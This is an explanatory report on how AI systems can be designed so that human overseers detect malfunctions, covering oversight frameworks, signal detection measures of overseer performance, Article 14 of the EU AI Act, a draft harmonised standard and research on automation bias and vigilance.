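# Designing AI systems so that human overseers can detect malfunction

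## What is an overseer asked to detect, and how is success measured?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system in use and step in when it goes wrong. Examples include a radiologist who checks the output of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, an air traffic controller who works alongside software that predicts collisions, and a hiring manager who starts from a program's scores for recorded interviews. Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, now requires providers (the organisations that develop AI systems and place them on the market) to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems are those in the product or use categories that are subject to the Act's strictest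 design duties.

Such a duty rests on the premise that engineers cannot remove every fault before a system goes into use, so someone has to catch the rest. Whether an overseer can do so depends a good deal on the system's design. An overseer won't correct an error that looks exactly like a right answer, or notice a slow decline in performance by reviewing a single case.

An overseer is a person an organisation assigns to monitor an AI system in use and intervene when it goes wrong. Malfunction means any departure from intended performance, from one wrong output to gradual decline or complete failure. This is broader than the everyday sense, so a tool that runs smoothly but misreads a scan has malfunctioned.

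*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent definition of human oversight. It was written by computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers who met at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight has to be deliberate, a doctor who happens to spot an error in a tool she uses is not yet its overseer. A hospital has to give her that job, train her for it and give the role a place in the organisation. She can still be both user and overseer, since the framework treats these as roles rather than as separate people.

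### Kinds of malfunction, and who can see them

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person checks individual outputs and can override them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review results from many cases over days, weeks or months, which can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain a model.

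The layers matter because a person must see more of a system's output to notice some malfunctions than others. The examples below follow Gaube and colleagues' cases of head scans and a program that scores job interviews.

| Malfunction | Example | Can one output reveal it? | Who can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single wrong output | The tool marks a harmless calcification as a bleed | Yes, to someone who can read the scan | Real-time overseer |
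| Bad input data | Poor audio garbles an applicant's transcript, and the suitability score falls | Yes, if the overseer has access to the recording or a quality warning | Real-time overseer |
| Unfamiliar case | The scan shows a brain after surgery, on which the tool performs poorly | Sometimes: the case looks unusual even where the output does not | Real-time overseer |
| Drift | A hospital changes its scanning protocol, and the tool's error rate creeps up | No | Someone watching aggregate data |
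| Worse results for one group | The program underrates applicants whose first language is not English | Rarely; a low score may simply be a fair one | Someone watching aggregate data, broken down by group |
| Complete failure | Scans stop reaching the server that runs the tool | Yes, if the missing output is conspicuous | Real-time overseer, with technical staff |

Some of these entries are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Bad input can be a one-off, such as a patient who moved in the scanner, or it can recur every day because a machine needs repair. The recurring fault is easier to recognise across many cases. Complete failure can also be hard to notice. If a tool's only visible output is a flag on suspicious scans, a list without flags may mean that it found no bleeding or that it received no images. A hiring manager may well notice that the program has mishandled one applicant's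 accent but have no way of knowing whether it does the same to everyone with that accent.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in their relation to the right answer, that can degrade performance. A careful overseer can miss it because one person may see too few cases to distinguish it from chance. Suppose a tool reads 1,000 head scans a month and gets 50 wrong, until a change of scanner raises the figure to 80. A radiologist who handles 100 of those scans would then see about eight errors a month instead of five. Even if she recognised every error, she would have seen eight or more in roughly one month out of eight at the old error rate. The increase is much clearer across all 1,000 scans, where 80 errors is more than four standard deviations above the usual count.

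For that reason Gaube and colleagues give systemic overseers the task of finding risks "not visible at the individual case level". Senior radiologists and safety teams would watch for changes in the tool's alert rate, clusters of cases in which doctors overrode it, unusual processing times and shifts after a software update. The group also warns that averaging can mask errors that matter clinically. The layers of oversight therefore have to report to one another. When the group tried its template on the hiring case, it found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

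*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. This definition excludes monitoring system performance, though an overseer may also have that duty, so much of the search for drift would be someone else's job. The narrower definition keeps the role manageable, but a deployer (the organisation that uses the system and assigns the overseers) that relied on it alone would have nobody looking for two of the six malfunctions in the table. The wider definition therefore suits the question of detection better.

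### What an overseer needs to know

Overseers also need different knowledge to detect different malfunctions. Domain expertise is skill in the task, such as reading scans or assessing job applicants. AI expertise is knowledge of how AI models work and fail, for example that they tend to do worse on data unlike their training data, or that a prediction made with high confidence can be wrong. System experience is practice with a particular system and its typical errors, such as mistaking calcifications for blood.

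Much writing on oversight blends these three kinds of knowledge. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically falls either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Gaube and colleagues combine all three kinds when they ask their radiologist for skill in head scans, an understanding of the technology and of a specific tool's limits, and an ability to recognise its failure modes.

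Domain expertise and familiarity with a particular AI system do not always go together. Hospitals sometimes send night-time scans to outside radiology services, which may use a different AI system from the hospital's own. A radiologist at such a service can have twenty years of domain expertise but no experience with the tool whose output she receives. A data scientist who has followed the tool since its installation may know precisely when its error rate rises but be unable to find a bleed on a scan. Sterz and colleagues also list domain expertise and overseer training as separate factors. In their analysis, domain expertise mainly improves the overseer's knowledge and can sometimes widen what she is able to do, while training could in principle improve every condition of effective oversight.

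### From a sign to an intervention

Overseers can't use their knowledge without something to apply it to. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for successful monitoring, each of which can fail while the others hold.

An overseer can detect a malfunction only if the relevant information is available. If a patient moved during the scan and the tool displays only a clean summary, the overseer has no cue to find. Information also helps little if it arrives after the patient has gone to surgery or is scattered across several computer systems that nobody opens side by side. Useful cues include outputs that depart from their expected distribution, violations of the field's rules, trustworthy uncertainty estimates, and signs that the tool is working under conditions unlike those in its training.

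Next, the overseer has to notice the cue. A tired reader with forty scans waiting may never look at a small grey warning in the corner of a crowded screen, even though the information is technically available. Interface design, alerts and training all affect whether the overseer notices the cue.

She then has to interpret the cue correctly. She may see a low confidence score, remember that the tool often gives low scores to scans it reads correctly, and carry on. Her earlier experience, the consequences she expects from a needless objection and the feedback she has received on past decisions all affect her interpretation. The scheme is useful for diagnosing failures because a missing data feed, a cluttered screen and a misunderstood score can all lead to the same missed bleed, but each needs a different remedy.

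Monitoring is only part of what oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The first is causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing doesn't give her this power. The second is epistemic access, which requires her to know enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind inevitably wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk, which someone with a conflicting goal may not.

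The three monitoring preconditions in effect divide epistemic access into parts. The remaining conditions explain why detection alone does not prevent harm. An overseer can recognise an error but lack the authority to overrule it, or keep quiet because every override requires a report that she would struggle to justify.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an overseer whose screen hid the signs of a malfunction was not morally responsible for missing it, regardless of her job title. Their analysis is a conceptual argument, not an experimental finding, and it leaves open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient" in a given setting. They say this vagueness is deliberate, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool demand different things, but it leaves deployers without a pass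 mark.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly calls oversight effective when human involvement has "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Reducing harm is the right goal, but it is hard to measure because serious harm is often rare, delayed and the result of several causes. Detection is easier to count. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight and propose analysing it with signal detection theory.

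Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. It treats a person's ability to distinguish two situations as separate from their readiness to say "yes". For an overseer, the two situations are a wrong output and a correct one, and "yes" means objecting.

In an example with invented numbers, the head-scan tool reads 1,000 scans a month for bleeding and is wrong on 50. The overseer catches 30 of these errors. She also wrongly objects to 95 of the 950 correct readings.

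| | Overseer objects | Overseer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | 30 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 50 |
| Tool is right | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct acceptances) | 950 |

Her hit rate, the share of the tool's errors that she catches, is 30/50, or 60%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she wrongly treats as errors, is 95/950, or 10%. Each row of the table yields one independent figure, because subtracting the hits from the 50 errors gives the misses, and subtracting the false alarms from the 950 correct outputs gives the correct acceptances.

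To turn the two rates into a measure of ability, the theory assumes that every scan leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong readings arouse more of it on average, but there is overlap: some errors look innocent and some correct readings look odd. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of reading, and the two curves have the same spread. The overseer objects whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the point midway between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

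d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The criterion is −½ (0.25 − 1.28), or about 0.5.

The same result follows from the curves. If the curve for correct readings is centred at zero and 10% of it lies above the threshold, the threshold is at 1.28. If 60% of the other curve lies above the threshold, that curve's centre is 0.25 higher, at 1.53. The midpoint between the centres is about 0.77, so the overseer's threshold is 0.51 above it. This positive criterion means that she is conservative, meaning she needs more suspicion than an unbiased observer would before she objects.

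### Why the hit rate misleads

A hospital would learn very little about its overseer from knowing only that she caught 60% of errors. Three more hypothetical overseers, given the same 1,000 scans, show why.

| Overseer | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct readings rejected (of 950) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original overseer | 30 | 95 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| One who objects to 60% of scans at random | 30 | 570 | 0 | −0.3 |
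| One with the original's ability, but readier to object | 40 | about 232 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| One who tells errors apart better | 40 | 95 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The random objector has the same hit rate as the original overseer but no ability to tell errors from correct readings, and she would reach 100% if she objected to every scan. The two overseers who catch 40 errors also have the same hit rate, but one of them has only lowered her threshold for objecting, which adds about 137 false alarms along with the ten extra catches. That trade may be worth making where a missed bleed can kill. But a designer who credits a new display with the improvement needs to know whether it helped the overseer see errors or only made her object more often.

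Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an overseer detects errors. The original overseer judges 885 of the 1,000 readings correctly, while a person who never objects judges 950 correctly and catches no errors. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives a related example from a memory test. One participant recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and mistakes 16% of new faces for old ones, while another recognises 98% and mistakes half. The first scores 84% correct overall and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2 because they differ in how readily they say "old", not in how well they tell old faces from new.

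A recent experiment found the same problem when AI models acted as overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five language models judge restaurant recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, a wrong answer inserted on purpose. The experiment varied how detailed an account of its own checking accompanied each recommendation. The pooled hit rate barely changed, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most elaborate one. In the most susceptible model, however, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Judged by hit rate alone, a reviewer that rejected almost everything would have looked near-perfect. The evidence needed to expose each error was always in view, and two of the five models barely reacted to the added detail, so the result is weak evidence about hidden errors or human overseers.

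The same measures work with people. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the design of the display both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

### Limits of the measures

Figures from different studies should be compared with care, because researchers define a hit differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct AI advice, and a false alarm means accepting incorrect advice. By those definitions, the head-scan overseer would have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. Her d′ would still be 1.5, but her criterion, c, would change from 0.5 to −0.5. That study also counts only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, which makes direct comparison harder still. The formula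 for c also varies. The worked tables in the OECS entry omit the minus sign, so a cautious observer has a negative score there.

If an overseer catches all 25 planted errors in a small test, her hit rate is 100%, for which z has no finite value. A common correction counts half an error as missed, which lowers the rate to 98%. The assumption that both curves have the same spread can also fail. Researchers then use versions of the theory that allow unequal spreads, or measures that trace performance over a range of thresholds.

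A harder problem is that calculating a hit rate requires knowing which 50 readings were wrong, and in ordinary use nobody has recorded the 20 errors the overseer missed. For some malfunctions, people also disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors an overseer should detect, and point out that measuring this requires first choosing a fairness standard. An objection to a hiring score could count as a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

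The d′ measure also ignores the consequences of errors. Failing to notice that the tool missed a haemorrhage and failing to notice that it raised a false alarm each count as one miss, although Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness partly by the severity of harm. The head-scan calculation also treats each reading as a separate decision, which suits a real-time overseer. Someone watching for drift would instead assess each month or software version, and a hit would be a real decline that she reports. There may be only one or two such declines in the life of a system, too few to give a reliable hit rate.

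## What does the EU AI Act require the design to provide?

Article 14 of the AI Act lists things that human overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do, and it requires providers to design the systems so that overseers can do these things. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives examples of high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring and AI safety components for robot-assisted surgery. The law itself does not set a minimum hit rate for overseers or a limit on their false alarms. It leaves most of the engineering detail to technical standards, and the standard on human oversight is still a draft.

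### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider therefore can't leave oversight for the hospital to arrange after it has bought the tool. A screen full of information that overseers cannot use would hardly satisfy the requirement for effective oversight.

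Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a further safeguard, and a provider cannot use it to excuse an inaccurate system.

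Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A provider can build a measure into the system "when technically feasible", specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the head-scan example, a warning about blurred images would be a built-in measure, while the hospital would be responsible for having senior radiologists review overridden results each month.

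Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do:

- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
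- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) mostly concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) concern causal power. The Act's definition of automation bias is narrower than the one above. It mentions only relying too much on the system's output, which describes a radiologist who accepts a false alarm better than one who overlooks a bleed because the system didn't flag it.

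Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 prescribes no other specific procedure for checking an output.

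### Detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"

Point (a) comes closest to a duty to make malfunction detectable. It requires that overseers be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The Act defines none of these terms. On a natural reading, a server that stops receiving scans is a dysfunction, a suitability score far outside the usual range is an anomaly, and drift and poor results for one group of applicants count as unexpected performance.

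Point (a) covers ordinary wrong outputs less clearly. If a provider states that its tool reads 95% of scans correctly, the hospital should expect about 50 errors in 1,000 scans. The provider could argue that point (a) covers departures from the stated error rate and not each error within it. That argument would help the provider little, because points (c) and (d) still require a design that lets the overseer interpret an individual output correctly and override it, so the five points have to be read together.

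Overseers can recognise unexpected performance only if they know what to expect. Article 13 so requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that can affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that overseers seem to be responsible for checking a system's accuracy against the level its provider expects. They add that the task is wider, since Article 14 also protects fundamental rights.

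Their example, taken from Langer and colleagues, is a program that selects candidates for job interviews. The provider declares that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The program then invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the program has missed the provider's target. The overseer might still judge the selection fair, and she would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on fixed statistical thresholds. The provider's figure gives her a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't determine whether the program has treated anyone unlawfully.

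The final wording of point (a) is weaker than the Commission's 2021 proposal. The proposal required that overseers be able to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final text says "properly understand" and adds the word "relevant" before "capacities". The proposal also called for overseers to detect "signs" of anomalies and address them "as soon as possible", but the final text omits both phrases.

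Requiring full understanding was never realistic. The Commission's own overview says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. "Properly" suggests understanding that is good enough for the job. A radiologist should know that the tool mistakes calcifications for blood, but she need not know how its internal calculations produce the mistake. The removal of "as soon as possible" is more regrettable, because a warning after surgery is of little use to the patient.

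All five points also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility makes sense, since a tool that only advises a doctor hardly needs the same stop procedure as an automatic insulin pump. Paragraph 3 roughly ties the oversight required to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no minimum level of detection. In the earlier worked example, the overseer caught 30 of the tool's 50 errors and wrongly rejected 95 correct readings. Article 14 does not settle whether a design with those results complies. A provider could argue that more warnings would slow the department down, and a patient's lawyer could point to the 20 missed errors.

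### How the duties divide between provider and deployer

According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German association for electrical engineering, the law gives providers design and information duties and gives deployers operational ones. The provisions that matter most for detection are these:

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
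| Article 9(5) | Provider | Consider the knowledge, experience and training to be expected of the deployer when choosing measures against risk |
| Article 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough to interpret, and supply instructions on its accuracy, limits and oversight measures |
| Article 14(3) | Provider, or deployer following the provider's specification | Put oversight measures in place |
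| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, report risks and suspend use where necessary |

Under Article 26(5), if a hospital has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

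Drift can go unnoticed by both the provider and the hospital. Suppose the hospital changes its scanning protocol and the tool's error rate rises. The provider may not know about the new protocol. The hospital does know, but its duty is to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If those instructions describe only how to check individual scans, staff can follow them and never calculate a monthly error rate. Article 72 separately requires the provider to monitor its systems after sale, though the provider may depend on deployers for much of the data. A provider that wants hospitals to notice drift should therefore specify in the instructions which figures to track, how often, and how large a change to report.

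Article 14(3) also lets providers rely on "either one or both" kinds of measure, so a provider could build little into the product and hand the deployer a long list of checks. The Act limits this, though imprecisely, by requiring that the design itself permit effective oversight and that the measures be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

### How far designs must differ by expertise

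Article 9(5) is the Act's main reference to differences in expertise. When a provider decides how to reduce the risks of using its system, it must give "due consideration" to the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect the deployer to have, and to the context in which the deployer will presumably use the system.

This duty requires providers to take expertise into account, but not to build separate interfaces for experts and novices. It also refers to the deployer, which is usually an organisation, rather than to the individual overseer. A large hospital may employ data scientists who understand the tool thoroughly, while the person reading scans has never worked with it. A provider that considers only the hospital's overall expertise would design for the wrong person. The list also doesn't separate the three kinds of knowledge distinguished in the previous section.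 For example, "experience" could mean twenty years of reading scans or six months with this particular tool.

Other provisions make the duty more demanding. Instructions under Article 13 must be comprehensible to deployers, and Article 14(4) concerns what the assigned overseers themselves can do. If a provider knows that caseworkers without technical training will oversee its benefits software, and the only sign of malfunction is a statistical chart they can't read, the design would probably not allow effective oversight, as the Act requires. The law thus requires a design to suit the overseers the provider can foresee. Where those overseers differ widely, the provider could comply by offering separate displays or a single display that everyone understands.

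### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by the safety legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III date to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I date to 2 August 2028 (Matheson, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, 2026). The December 2027 date would apply to the program that scores job interviews, and the August 2028 date would normally apply to the head-scan tool because it is a medical device.

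Late standards were a main reason for the delay. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* explains that providers would otherwise have faced obligations before the technical specifications were complete, and that some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities and inspection bodies.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act covers a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although the position of public authorities is less clear. A hospital that installs a head-scan tool in 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore run it for years without the Article 14 features. For cars, civil aviation and rail, the Act's requirements apply mainly through sector-specific legislation.

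### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. Following it is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Such a standard could turn the Act's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" into specific requirements that engineers can implement and inspectors can check.

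The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" means it has not yet been adopted. The German standards institute (DIN) released it for comment on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector. Its published table of contents gives a fair idea of its approach.

The draft begins with risk management, with headings on identifying risk scenarios, then a "reaction timeframe", then selecting and documenting measures. This order suits detection because the time available determines which measures can work. If an overlooked bleed becomes dangerous within an hour, a review at the end of the week won't protect the patient. The reaction timeframe may also restore some of the urgency that Article 14 lost when the words "as soon as possible" were removed. Further headings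 cover overload and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as when a system acts within milliseconds.

The draft then sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, people examine what the system has already done, which is well suited to finding drift and worse results in one group. In alert-triggered intervention, the system or another monitoring tool alerts the overseer when she is needed. She doesn't have to watch constantly, but she may miss an error that triggers no alert. In continuous monitoring, a person follows the system as it operates. For the head-scan tool, a provider could combine an alert for poor images with a monthly review of error rates.

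Another part of the draft limits what providers can leave to deployers. It has headings on the conditions for deployer-implemented measures and on "limitations on residual risk", the risk left after other precautions. This could close some of the gap left by the words "either one or both" in Article 14(3). The draft also covers support for interpreting outputs, training material for overseers, and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state. Two short clauses cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it.

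### What followed the public enquiry

German organisations could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and BSI invited comments in Britain on its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page. No result of the enquiry appears to be public yet. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional and temporary procedure to speed up delayed AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they publish the standard without the usual formal vote and address the comments in the next version.

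Part 3 grew out of an earlier combined draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. If this procedure covers it, the first edition could closely resemble the text released in August, and a hospital that pointed out a weakness in the clause on alerts might have to wait for the second edition to see it corrected. The procedure saves time at the stage when people who run oversight day to day have their best opportunity to improve the text.

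The standard would take legal effect only once the Commission cited it, even if it had already been published. The first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286:2026, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A provider that follows it in full still has to show separately that overseers can detect malfunction. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how these standards are developed, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

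### International and Spanish guidance

Two other documents can help providers but have less legal weight. ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard, with a German comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. Even when finished, it would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 14 unless the European bodies adopted it as a harmonised standard and the Commission cited it.

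Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a more practical guide, which it states is not legally binding and neither replaces nor develops the legislation (AESIA, 2025). The guide came out of a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The agency last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus and the separate draft on human oversight. Following the guide may help a provider explain its choices to the agency, but does not give the provider a presumption of conformity.

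The guide goes further than the Act by recommending that the interface serve both technical and non-technical people, with language adapted to each. In its example of software that proposes welfare payments, the officials who grant aid receive plain-language information about the software's accuracy and how consistently it treats similar families. The technicians who monitor the software receive the same information in technical form. The guide also suggests a "forced error" mode, which plants errors in a test environment to see whether overseers notice them.

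### The objection that awareness is not enough

Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this neglects the causes of the bias and gives the duty to the provider, which controls only some of them. They cite research linking the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability, task difficulty and how an interface presents information. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but in a hospital, for example, the deployer decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift and how she is trained. A tired radiologist with many scans left to read may accept the tool's answer even if she knows about automation bias.

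They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. The duty would be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind and a single missed error is seldom proof of bias. Re-creating the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. An expert could instead examine the working conditions and records, including time stamps that might show signs of inattention. For now, they regard expert testimony as the only viable way to prove bias.

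Laux and Ruschemeier argue that issuing a warning is not enough if the warning does not work, because Article 14(1) requires the provider to make effective oversight possible. They also read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 to mean that the "competence, training and authority" a deployer must ensure would include awareness of automation bias. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

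The cautious wording also has some merit. Researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in high-risk settings and what reduces it, and a fixed list of remedies in a law for every sector would suit some systems badly. Measures against over-reliance can also backfire. Constant reminders that the tool could be mistaken, for example, might lower the overseer's threshold for objecting without making her better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. For this reason, Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on human–AI interaction, including research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

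The draft standard addresses part of their objection. They suggested that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubted that lawmakers or standards bodies would want to impose the expense. The draft now includes a clause on such testing, but it takes up less than a page, and "testing" could mean anything from an experiment with real overseers to a much lighter check. The draft may therefore push providers to address the causes of automation bias that lie in the design. Workload and staffing remain mostly the responsibility of the deployer, whose duty depends on how broadly courts read Article 26(2).

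### The objection that people cannot do the job

Ben Green makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the functions these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for its mistakes.

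Green's survey predates the final text of the AI Act, which differs in some ways from the policies he criticises. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, so having a person present is not enough. The Act also sets separate requirements for accuracy and risk management. Article 14(1) implies that a provider may not sell a system for high-risk use if nobody could oversee it effectively.

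The Act also gives some protection against the use of human overseers to avoid regulation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, adding a human to the process does not remove a system's high-risk status. EU data protection law provides another check. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Under that judgment, a loan decision could count as automated if an automated score had decisively shaped it, even though a person at the bank had the power to decide otherwise.

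Article 6(3) still leaves a loophole of the kind Green worries about. It exempts some systems from the high-risk rules, including certain systems that check a completed human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". Providers decide for themselves, before sale, whether a system is exempt. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can lead a reviewer to defer to such a system anyway, and that Article 14 does not apply to it because it is exempt.

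These replies show that the Act is better designed than a bare requirement for a human in the loop, but they don't refute Green's empirical claim, because a legal duty to make oversight effective can't give people an ability they lack. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit the plan to public review before adopting it. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to test a system with real overseers before it goes on sale.

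## Why do people miss malfunctions in systems they are watching?

Ben Green's doubts about human overseers are consistent with many experiments on people who monitor machines, most of which predate modern AI. This research points to four causes of missed malfunctions. Attention fades during long periods of monitoring. People overlook things that rarely occur. They check a machine that performs consistently less often when they have other work to do. And people who no longer do a task themselves can lose the skill and awareness of the situation they need to judge how it is being done.

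### Following a wrong output and missing an unflagged problem

Automation bias includes two kinds of mistake. A radiologist who accepts a head-scan tool's false mark makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a bleed because the tool did not mark it makes an error of omission.

Radiologists usually find it harder to avoid missing a bleed the AI tool left unmarked than to avoid accepting a false mark. A false mark at least gives the radiologist a place to check. A scan with an unmarked bleed looks the same on her worklist as hundreds of healthy scans, so she would have to search the whole image as if she had no tool. She could be good at rejecting false marks but poor at finding unmarked bleeds, and a single hit rate for both would hide the difference.

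In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead both experts and beginners to make errors of omission (missing problems the aid doesn't flag) and commission (following the aid's wrong advice). They also concluded that attention plays a central part in both complacency and bias.

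### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more of the radar blips from submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a clock-like display whose hand moved in single steps and occasionally made a double step, which the observer had to report. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, there were about 12 double steps per half-hour, and a shift usually lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and more gradually after that. Many later experiments found the same pattern,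 now called the vigilance decrement. The decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

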